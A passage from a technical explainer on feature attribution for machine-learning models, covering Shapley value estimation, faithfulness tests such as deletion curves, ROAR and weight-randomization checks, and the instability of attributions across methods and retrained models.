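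Newer estimators need fewer runs. Many sample each group together with its complement, the features it leaves out. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain that this helps because Shapley values depend only on the difference in payoff between each group and its complement, and paired sampling filters out everything else. Their method, OddSHAP, fits only the part of the game that affects Shapley values, including joint effects of several features. On a crime dataset with 101 features and about 11,000 sampled groups, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for the next best method and 2.7 for averaging over random orders.

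### TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP

TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a recursion that goes down each tree and tracks what proportion of all groups would reach each leaf. The values are exact, and the running time is proportional to T · L · D² for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6, that is about 2.3 million elementary steps, however many features the dataset has. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the time further while keeping the values exact.

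TreeSHAP's Shapley values are exact for the chosen game, and it offers two. When a split uses an unknown feature, the original version follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training examples that took it. This imitates the conditional game, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it cannot credit a feature that the trees never use. The later version computes Shapley values for the interventional game.

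For neural networks, Deep SHAP combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT's backward pass. Sundararajan and Najmi object that computing scores layer by layer loses the guarantees of the axioms. As with AttnLRP, the scores for a product of three factors depend on where the programmer puts the brackets.

### What uniqueness guarantees

Lundberg and Lee used a uniqueness theorem to argue for SHAP. They concluded that only Shapley values meet three requirements. The scores must add up to the output, and missing features must score 0. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group of other features as before, that feature's score must not fall.

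The theorem's three requirements do not guarantee a unique rule, because Lundberg and Lee wrongly dropped symmetry as redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the function x1 · x2 · x3. A rule that always adds the features in the order x1, x2, x3 meets all three requirements but gives the whole output to x3. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness after adding a symmetry condition.

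This repair doesn't address the more serious objection, which is that the theorem takes the game as given, and the games above produce different scores for the same prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to choose among the games. The axioms can hold for the game while failing for the model. In the copied-feature example, the model ignores x2, but x2 is not a dummy in the conditional game, because knowing its value changes the expected output.

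Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state axioms about the model itself. Only Shapley values with a baseline satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry, independence from units and the property described above that integrated gradients violates. The user still has to choose the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi see as partly an advantage. A lender can give the baseline the same age as a rejected applicant, so that the explanation credits only what the applicant can change.

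### When the decisive feature scores zero

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that, for some models, even exact Shapley values assign a score of 0 to a feature that settles the prediction and a larger score to one that is irrelevant to it.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small example with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If x1 = 1, the model outputs 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs −½ when x2 = 0 and 1½ when x2 = 1. At (1, 1), x1 guarantees the output of 1 whatever x2 is. The average outputs are ¾ when nothing is known, 1 when x1 is known, 1¼ when x2 is known, and 1 when both are known. The scores are

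φ1 = ½ · (1 − ¾) + ½ · (1 − 1¼) = 0

φ2 = ½ · (1¼ − ¾) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ¼

The interventional and conditional games both give this result because the features are independent. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous model with a limit on its steepness that has the same problem, so the problem does not depend on jumps in the model.

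Feature x1 scores 0 because knowing it raises the expected output by ¼ if it arrives first and lowers it by ¼ if it arrives second, so its contributions cancel out. The scores correctly divide the difference between this prediction and the average one. But they do not show which features would have to change for the prediction to change, and a user who reads 0 as "this feature did not matter" will be wrong.

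Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the game it is applied to. In one of their corrected games, a group of features has payoff 1 if knowing their values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Here only x1 guarantees the prediction by itself, so the scores are (1, 0). A feature scores 0 in this game exactly when it appears in no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. For the alarm, the corrected game gives (½, ½), because neither reading alone guarantees an output of 1.

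The corrected scores cannot be negative, so they do not show which features lowered the output. Checking a guarantee can also be hard. For some Boolean circuits, ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute exactly, but the corrected scores are NP-hard to compute, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The program nuSHAP therefore samples orders of arrival and, for complex models, checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases.

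In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's, scoring agreement from 0 to 1 with more weight on the top few features. Average agreement ranged from almost 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of irises. They see essentially no correlation between the tools and call for important findings based on SHAP to be reassessed. The choice of game therefore matters in practice, but the tools answer different questions, so their disagreement alone does not show how often SHAP misled anyone.

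### Joint effects and interaction scores

Kumar and colleagues trace another difficulty to the axioms, which single out Shapley values only if additivity is included. Adding up separate contributions can hide how features work together. For example, the product of the two coin flips, ab, and their average, (a + b)/2, both output 1 when a and b are +1, and both give each flip a score of ½. But turning over one coin lowers the product to −1 and the average only to 0, while turning over both leaves the product at 1 and lowers the average to −1.

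Any game can be broken down into one amount m(T) for each group T, namely what the group earns beyond the amounts of all its smaller groups. The Shapley value divides each of these amounts equally among the group's members:

φi = Σ m(T) / |T|, summed over all groups T that contain i

Each coin contributes ½ to the average on its own. Neither coin contributes anything to the product alone, but together they contribute 1.

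An *interaction index* reports such joint effects instead of dividing them up. For two features it is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

This quantity is 1 for the alarm and for the product of the coins, and 0 for the average of the coins. For the alarm that outputs the larger of two readings, it is −1 when both read 1, since either sensor alone is enough. With more features, the *Shapley interaction index* averages this quantity over groups of the other features. The Banzhaf index also averages it, but gives every group equal weight.

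The number of possible interactions grows quickly. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 79 million groups of up to five words. SPEX, a method from 2025, handles texts of about 1,000 words by assuming that only a few groups matter, but it still needs around 20,000 model runs for a text of 100 words.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that the strong interactions in language models tend to be nested, meaning that if three words matter jointly, pairs among them usually do too. Boosted decision trees, which add one split at a time, learn such patterns easily. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, records the model's outputs and trains trees to predict them. It then extracts the interactions from the trees and keeps the strongest, about 200 in their tests. It matched SPEX with a tenth of the runs and predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better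 than a linear fit with one weight per word.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues also cite a finding that ordinary SHAP scores, which divide one output among the words, predict the model's outputs on randomly masked text worse than a constant would. One likely reason is that Kernel SHAP puts most weight on groups with almost none or almost all of the words, while random masks remove about half.

Trees that imitate a model also make their own errors. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which computes the trees' interactions exactly and can then estimate a correction from the differences between the trees' predictions and the model's outputs. On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and a regression method based on Kernel SHAP. The correction becomes unreliable as the groups of features get larger,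 and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Their rule of thumb for triples among 100 features is far more than 10,000 samples.

The results can be hard to understand even when they are computed quickly. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) examined SPEX on questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, and found that complex interactions between words remain hard for researchers to interpret. The human annotations available for comparison only listed relevant words, so researchers could use them to confirm that SPEX had found the right words but not that it had combined them correctly.

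## Faithfulness: how scores are tested against the model

An attribution is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses this definition. An attribution is *plausible* to the extent that it matches what a person expects to see. For the network that read digits from the brightness of a corner, the edge detector's tracing of the digit was plausible, but the map that highlighted the corner was faithful.

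Faithfulness tests have no known correct answer to compare scores with. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, we would not need to estimate which features matter to a model if we already knew. When a heat map looks strange, the fault may therefore lie with the method, the model or the altered test input. This ambiguity made Sundararajan and colleagues distrust experiments. A map for "sheep" that highlights an empty green hillside may even be right, because some image classifiers report sheep on lush hills where there are none.

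*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions that address these worries. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input in specified ways, and training must have prepared the model for inputs changed in those ways. Gradients tend to fail the first condition when the change is more than slight. Ablation tends to fail the second because it gives the model unfamiliar inputs.

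### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test replaces features with a baseline value, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the output after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the output curve is good. The insertion test starts from an input made up of baseline values and restores the features in the same order. The output should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

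The deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores. For the alarm min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, the deletion curve is 1, 0, 0 and the insertion curve is 0, 0, 1, whichever sensor is changed first. The attributions (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) therefore get the same results, and neither test can determine how to divide the output of 1 between the two sensors.

Two related measures for text apply to a selected set of words instead of a full ranking. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the selected words are deleted, and should be high. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only those words remain, and should be low. For the alarm's output with x1 selected, both drops are 1, which is the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. For an alarm that outputs the larger of two readings, both equal to 1, selecting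 one reading makes both drops 0, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency. The measures conflict because of how the features work together, and neither selection is obviously a mistake.

The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for the attribution methods. In the investment model, setting the first investment to zero lowers the prediction by $105,000 and setting the second to zero lowers it by $10,000, so a ranking by gradient times input does best. If the test instead adds a random amount of up to a dollar to an investment, the prediction moves by at most $1.05 for the first and $10 for the second, so a ranking by slopes does best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the best method also depends on the baseline for linear models in general. The optimal methods include gradient times input, integrated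 gradients and occlusion when the baseline is zero, and are plain gradients and SmoothGrad when the test adds uniform noise.

Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, using the image network ResNet-50. The deletion rankings changed greatly with the baseline. The insertion rankings were much steadier, but this was because insertion starts with images unlike any the network has seen, and about 80% of the score came from such images. The test mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image look normal again. None of the usual baselines both removed information well and kept images close to the training data. Many produced confident predictions even when shown to the network on their own.

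A test can also favour a method that works the way the test does. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some tests mainly measure how closely the explainer resembles the test, and mentions LIME, which, like these tests, relies on altered inputs. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), even a deliberately absurd attribution map called Fake-CAM outscored leading methods on existing measures.

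For language models, some researchers remove words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in this approach. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60% of the words, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 20%, so the first can look better on sufficiency (how well the kept words preserve the output) merely because it keeps more text. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to whatever power gives all methods the same average. In their experiments with Llama and Mistral models, no method was then consistently best on sufficiency.

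Papers that propose a new method still usually test it by deletion and insertion, and the new method usually wins. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), the proposed method won all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions. In *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that reason about images, the new method scored 0.603 on one insertion test, against 0.560 for AttnLRP. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed image patches in two orders, most important first and least important first, and subtracted one area from the other. On photographs, its own method came first with 0.382, against 0.369 for the runner-up, but the runner-up was slightly ahead when only the most-important-first order was counted. People who propose a method also choose the test, the baseline and the competing methods, so comparisons by outsiders deserve more weight.

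### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues wanted to know whether accuracy falls in a deletion test because information is gone or because the pictures look odd. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times over.
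4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the scores.

Retraining makes a large difference. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, the original network classified only 0.5% correctly, but a retrained one still reached 63.53%. Most of the fall in the ordinary deletion test was evidently due to the network's unfamiliarity with the altered pictures.

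Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random choice of pixels on all three image collections. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but drops negative values at every ReLU in the backward pass. SmoothGrad did not help, but two of its variants did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other takes their variance.

Because ROAR retrains the network, it measures how much information about the correct answer remains in the pictures for a new network to find, not what the old network used. Its results therefore don't show that the popular methods are worthless. For example, the model from the section on Shapley values outputs x1 and ignores x2, in data where x2 is a copy of x1. The scores (1, 0) are faithful. But if we remove x1 and retrain, the new model uses x2, accuracy stays perfect, and the faithful scores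 do badly on ROAR.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can delay the fall in accuracy, and recommend removing different amounts to detect it. They defend retraining with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carry information about the label. They test the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy drops quickly without retraining, which they count as an error of the ordinary test, but with retraining it holds until 75% of the features are gone.

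But all 16 features in this dataset also share a disturbance. A least-squares model, the kind fitted here, can use the uninformative features to estimate that disturbance and subtract it from the informative ones. The model therefore generally gives the uninformative features weight, and its accuracy may fall when they are removed because it depends on them. If so, the ordinary test correctly measures how much the trained model depends on these features, while ROAR correctly measures how informative they are in the data.

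ROAR also favours smooth maps. In a small-image experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, but blurring that method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a later variant, ROAD. A likely cause is redundancy between neighbouring pixels, which lets a network predict an isolated missing pixel but not a missing region. This may also help explain why the two squared variants did well, as they tended to remove whole objects.

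### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a much weaker requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which was that a map explaining a trained network should at least change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

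Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. (The theory of why some backward rules lose the later layers, covered in the section on conservation, points the same way.)

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A person could still make out the bird in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But with the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so shapes from the picture appear in the map whatever the weights are. An engineer who looks only at absolute values could mistake the map of a randomized network for that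 of a working one.

Later work weakened the case for using this test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) applied it to networks trained to classify one of two objects in specially built images. Guided Backprop passed on these tasks, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that a method scores better on the test if it adds noise to its maps. The test rewards low similarity between the two maps, and similarity is lowest when the maps are unrelated random noise. They prove this for the structural similarity index, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used.

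Their second objection is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, changing the upper layers cannot make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomization. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. In ResNet-34, one such network, the class scores before and after randomizing a layer were clearly correlated. The model had changed less than the test assumes, so a faithful map should have changed less too.

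Binder and colleagues tested attribution methods by covering image regions with blurred patches. Guided Backprop and LRP did clearly better than gradients and integrated gradients in this test, although they do poorly in the randomization test. Several of these researchers had helped invent LRP, but the argument about noise does not depend on which method one prefers.

### Planted ground truth

Another approach is to build a task in which the right place to look is known. In *CLEVR-XAI*, the network sees three to ten simple objects on a grey surface and answers a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The sphere's outline serves as the answer key. The main measure is the share of relevance inside the outline:

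mass accuracy = relevance inside the object / relevance in the whole image

A second measure selects the top-scoring pixels, as many as the object contains, and counts how many of them lie on the object. The test uses unaltered pictures and the original network, so it avoids the main objections to deletion and ROAR.

On the simple questions, which concern a single object, LRP put 85% of the relevance on the right object, integrated gradients 71%, Guided Backprop 58% and plain gradients 49%. Grad-CAM was among the worst. Each method used the settings that scored best on this benchmark, an option users don't have. Integrated gradients fell from 71% to 27% when the baseline was black instead of the average colour.

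The answer key assumes that the network relies only on the object the question is about. But to find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may have to check that the other spheres are large or red, and some relevance on them would then be faithful. The benchmark's justification is that a question about an object's colour can be answered only from the object itself, and restricting the test to such questions hardly changed the results. That makes the assumption reasonable, but the network could still be using the other objects.

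A planted shortcut, like the corner that revealed the digits, allows a firmer check because removing it shows whether the network uses it. *XAI-Units* (2025) adapts unit tests from software engineering to attribution methods, on the grounds that most other measures only compare methods with each other.

We can sometimes know everything about a model and still not know which scores are correct. For the alarm, there are good arguments for both (1, 0) and (½, ½), even though we know exactly how it works. Planted tests work in the easier cases, where one feature clearly should get most of the credit or none.

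### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Captum includes two measures from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). *Infidelity* checks whether the scores predict the size of the output's changes, so it uses more than their order. Let I be a random change that someone subtracts from the input, and φ the attribution:

infidelity = E[(φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The product φ · I is the predicted drop in the output, and the remaining term is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. Here φ is a list of slopes, so a contribution must first be divided by the feature's distance from its baseline.

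For the alarm at (1, 3), let I silence the first sensor, the second or both, with equal probability. The output drops by 1 each time. Contributions of (1, 0) predict drops of 1, 0 and 1, so their infidelity is (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = ⅓. Contributions of (½, ½) predict drops of ½, ½ and 1, so theirs is (¼ + ¼ + 0)/3 = ⅙. Scores of (⅔, ⅔) have the lowest possible infidelity, 1/9, but they add up to more than the output.

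Now let I be a small change to each reading. The output changes by exactly as much as x1 does, so (1, 0) has an infidelity of 0 and ranks above (½, ½). Changing the input differently has reversed the ranking. This fits the paper's finding that many existing methods are each optimal for some choice of I. An infidelity figure therefore means little without a description of how the inputs were changed.

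*Maximum sensitivity* measures how much the attribution itself can change when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A lower maximum sensitivity is also better. When the alarm's readings go from (1, 1.01) to (1, 0.99), integrated gradients make the jump described earlier, a distance of about 1.4. The Shapley values barely move, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.495). But a method that gave every input the same scores would have a perfect maximum sensitivity of 0, so the measure can detect erratic scores but doesn't test whether steady ones are right. The 2019 paper shows that a suitable amount of smoothing can improve both measures at once.

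### Current benchmarks, and whether the tests agree

The older results for image networks already conflict. The table combines the results of the tests described above. The retraining result for Grad-CAM comes from the small-image experiment.

| Method | Random weights | Remove and retrain | Blurred patches | CLEVR-XAI, simple questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Worse than random | Weak | 49% |
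| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Worse than random | Weak | 71% |
| Guided Backprop | Fails | Worse than random | Strong | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Among the best | Not tested | Among the worst |
| LRP | Poor | Not tested | Strong | 85% |

Two large comparisons from 2026 cover newer architectures. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight image networks, seven of them transformers or related designs. They first checked whether each map's brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM's did for 98% of images on ResNet-50 but only 55% on one of the newest designs, where a random pixel would fall inside the box about 61% of the time. Across all pairs of networks, the rankings of methods had an average correlation of 0.35, so a method's success on an older network is weak evidence that it will work on a newer one.

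The box also flattered the winners. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 100% on one transformer, yet only 51% of its map's total brightness lay within the object's exact outline. No method exceeded 60% on any network in this stricter test, which covered six of the methods. (Both tests assume that the network relies on the object, so they measure faithfulness only indirectly.)

Nishankar and colleagues tested faithfulness directly with *faithfulness correlation*, which replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the sum of each set's scores with the resulting drop in the output. All average correlations lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). But each set contained only 224 of about 50,000 pixels, and the scores' signs had been removed beforehand, so evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. The result is therefore stronger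 evidence against this common set-up than for the methods being equally good.

In their maximum sensitivity results, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, averaged 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on a standard vision transformer. When they repeated the measurement on 100 images, the transformer's median was 2.0 and its worst value was 523, so a few images accounted for most of the average. The most stable method on that transformer, which scored 0.09, produced nearly flat maps that located objects poorly.

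Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods with 17 measures in *DocXEval*, on transformers that read scanned documents such as receipts and forms. Occlusion was the most faithful method overall, and most of the simple backward-pass methods did poorly. But occlusion is slow. In the image benchmark it took 11 seconds per picture, compared with about 0.02 seconds for SmoothGrad.

Several faithfulness measures in *DocXEval* ranked the methods similarly, including faithfulness correlation, which had been useless in the image benchmark. One likely reason is that the document test replaced whole words and image patches, 20% to 60% of them at a time, which changed the output noticeably. A version of infidelity that uses noisy baselines did not correlate with any other faithfulness measure.

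The agreement is encouraging, but the measures that agree all work by replacing parts of the input and checking how the output changes, so they share the same weaknesses. Occlusion, which scored best, works the same way. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different kinds of measure and reporting where they disagree.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each disagree with another about which of two explanations ranks higher. They argue that the word "faithful" leaves several choices unspecified, such as which changes to the input count. Those choices have to depend on what the explanation is for. A lender's notice to a rejected applicant, for example, lists a few reasons, so a test for it should score short lists of reasons. The purpose may not determine other choices, such as the baseline.

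### What passing a test establishes

A randomization test can reject a method if its map stays the same when the network's behaviour has changed completely, because such a map cannot help anyone debug the network. The tester has to check that the behaviour changed, for instance by comparing the class scores before and after randomization.

Passing the weight-randomization test establishes very little, since even random dots pass. If you reverse the sign of every score in a gradient map, the new map shows every pixel that raises the output as lowering it, and is wrong wherever the gradient is right. But the reversed map changes exactly as much as the gradient map when the model's weights are randomized, so it passes whenever the gradient map does.

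A good deletion curve is better evidence, because it shows that the top-ranked features together matter to this model when the chosen baseline replaces them, though it does not confirm the sizes of the scores. If a method finds a shortcut deliberately planted in a model, it can find similar shortcuts in similar networks. For example, an engineer who suspects that a model relies on hospital logos in X-ray images can train a copy that is known to rely on them and check whether the method highlights the logos. If it does not, a map of the original model with no logos highlighted is not evidence that the model ignores them.

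## Stability: when methods and retrained models disagree

An attribution can change when an engineer switches to another method, alters the input slightly, or retrains the model with a different random seed. Such a change isn't necessarily a fault, because two methods may measure different things and a small change in the input can change which features matter. A retrained model may also use its features differently, and an explanation that stays the same when the model's behaviour changes is wrong.

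### Two methods, one prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought that score sizes were not comparable across methods, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan refusal in which one method scored bankruptcy as contributing to the refusal and another as counting against it.

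Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method gives income, debt and age the scores 5, 3 and −2, and another gives them 4, 1 and 3. For the top three features by absolute score, the measures are:

- *Feature agreement*, the share of top features that both lists contain, is 1.
- *Rank agreement*, which also requires the same position, is ⅓, because only income matches.
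- *Sign agreement*, which requires the same sign but not the same position, is ⅔.
- *Signed rank agreement*, which requires both, is ⅓.
- *Pairwise rank agreement*, the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, is ⅔.
- *Rank correlation* compares the two orders as a whole and is ½.

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. One of their models was a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, partly because the data have only seven features. Any two lists of five share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs,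 the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole segments, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

In the COMPAS results, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. The first group gives slopes and the second gives contributions, so much of the measured disagreement is not a fault in either method. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of altering the input and a rule for the output when some features are missing. They advise users to check first that both methods explain the same output and score the same features. If all of this matches and the scores still differ, a numerical error, such as one from using too few samples, becomes a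 likely cause.

The people Krishna and colleagues studied seldom worked this way. In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of COMPAS explanations. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. They often said they chose a method because it had better theory or was more recent, because its result matched their intuition, or because people usually use LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreement, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. These numbers are small, but choosing the explanation that matches intuition makes it harder to discover unexpected model behavior.

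Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that their scores are correct, because a developer can train a model to increase it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for example, makes this agreement part of the training objective. People can also make scores misleading on purpose, so a reassuring attribution from someone with an interest in the result needs independent checking.

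### One method, nearly identical inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed that similar inputs can receive very different explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues found that changes too small to see can drastically alter a heat map without changing the predicted class. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reviews both results, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes stability under small changes as an axiom for explanations.

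Applied strictly, this axiom would exclude some correct attributions. For the alarm, integrated gradients change from (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) to (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 at both. Raising x1 by 0.005 raises the output at (1, 1.01) but not at (1.01, 1), so a different sensor limits the alarm at each input. A method meant to identify the limiting sensor must therefore give different attributions at the two inputs.

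*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticizes definitions of robustness that consider only the size of the change in the input, and proposes a measure based on how similar the model's outputs are. This helps when a small change alters the prediction, since the scores should then change too. But as the alarm shows, a model can give the same output for different reasons. A better check is to alter the same feature at both inputs and see whether the model responds differently. If it responds the same way but the scores differ, the difference probably comes from the attribution method.

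A good explanation sometimes has to change with the input. If someone shifts a photograph ten pixels to the right and the network still relies on the same object, the heat map should also shift ten pixels to the right. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* trains the network itself to use matching evidence after such changes, because adjusting only the explanation would hide the model's inconsistency.

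A method can also be stable on one network and unstable on another, as Grad-CAM++ was in the image benchmark. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability is a property of the method and model together, and cites a study of medical images in which maps reproduced poorly across architectures. An engineer therefore has to test stability on the network they are using.

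### One method, equally accurate models

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models with about the same accuracy. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks to separate three sources of chance: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. They compared only similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class for the same input, and measured how many top-scoring features their attributions shared. Changing the initial weights generally reduced this overlap most on tabular data, while the three sources differed less in their effect on images. The pattern was similar across attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP.

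How closely two models' relevance scores agree also depends on the kinds of model compared. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on each of 24 datasets. On cases where all five predicted the same class, 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models' SHAP scores had a rank correlation below 0.5. In a further experiment that included neural networks, the share below 0.5 was 10.0% for two tree models, 34.4% for two neural networks, and 40.1% for a linear model and a tree model.

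Some of the gap between linear and tree models may come from the software, since Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, and the two can represent absent features differently. With LIME on five datasets, the gap in average rank correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP in the main study. Models that predict the same class may also agree only loosely, because one may give that class a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99.

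Two models can receive different scores even when the attribution method works correctly. Suppose x2 always equals x1 in the data. A model that outputs x1 and a model that outputs x2 then make the same predictions on that data, but with a baseline of zero, the correct scores at (1, 1) are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. The models differ only on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. If a method is implementation-invariant, as exact integrated gradients is, different scores for the same input and baseline mean that the two models compute different functions. Some LRP rules are not implementation-invariant, so their scores can differ even when the functions are identical.

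Each list of scores describes one trained model, not the data. A scientist who concludes from the first model that x1 matters in nature and x2 does not is relying on a difference that arose by chance in training.

### Why no ranking can have everything

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on what a ranking of strongly correlated features can achieve. Their theorem concerns average importance, such as the mean absolute SHAP score of each feature over many examples. They define three properties:

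- A *faithful* ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's average score for j is higher.
- A *stable* ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- A *complete* ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of scores adding up to the output.)

Suppose one model scores j higher than k, and an equally good model scores k higher than j. The argument is short:

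1. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say j above k.
2. A stable ranking keeps this order for both models.
3. A ranking faithful to the second model puts k above j, which contradicts step 2.

The theorem depends on such pairs of models existing, which Caraker and colleagues argue for by symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside a model gives an equally accurate model with the scores exchanged. For example, 0.7x1 + 0.3x2 becomes 0.3x1 + 0.7x2.

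Correlation explains why training might produce such lopsided models. Suppose the best model is 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each lopsided model's prediction then differs from the best model's by 0.2(x1 − x2) or its negative, so the mean squared difference is 0.08 · (1 − ρ). This is 0.08 for uncorrelated features but only 0.0016 at ρ = 0.98, where all three models fit the training data almost equally well.

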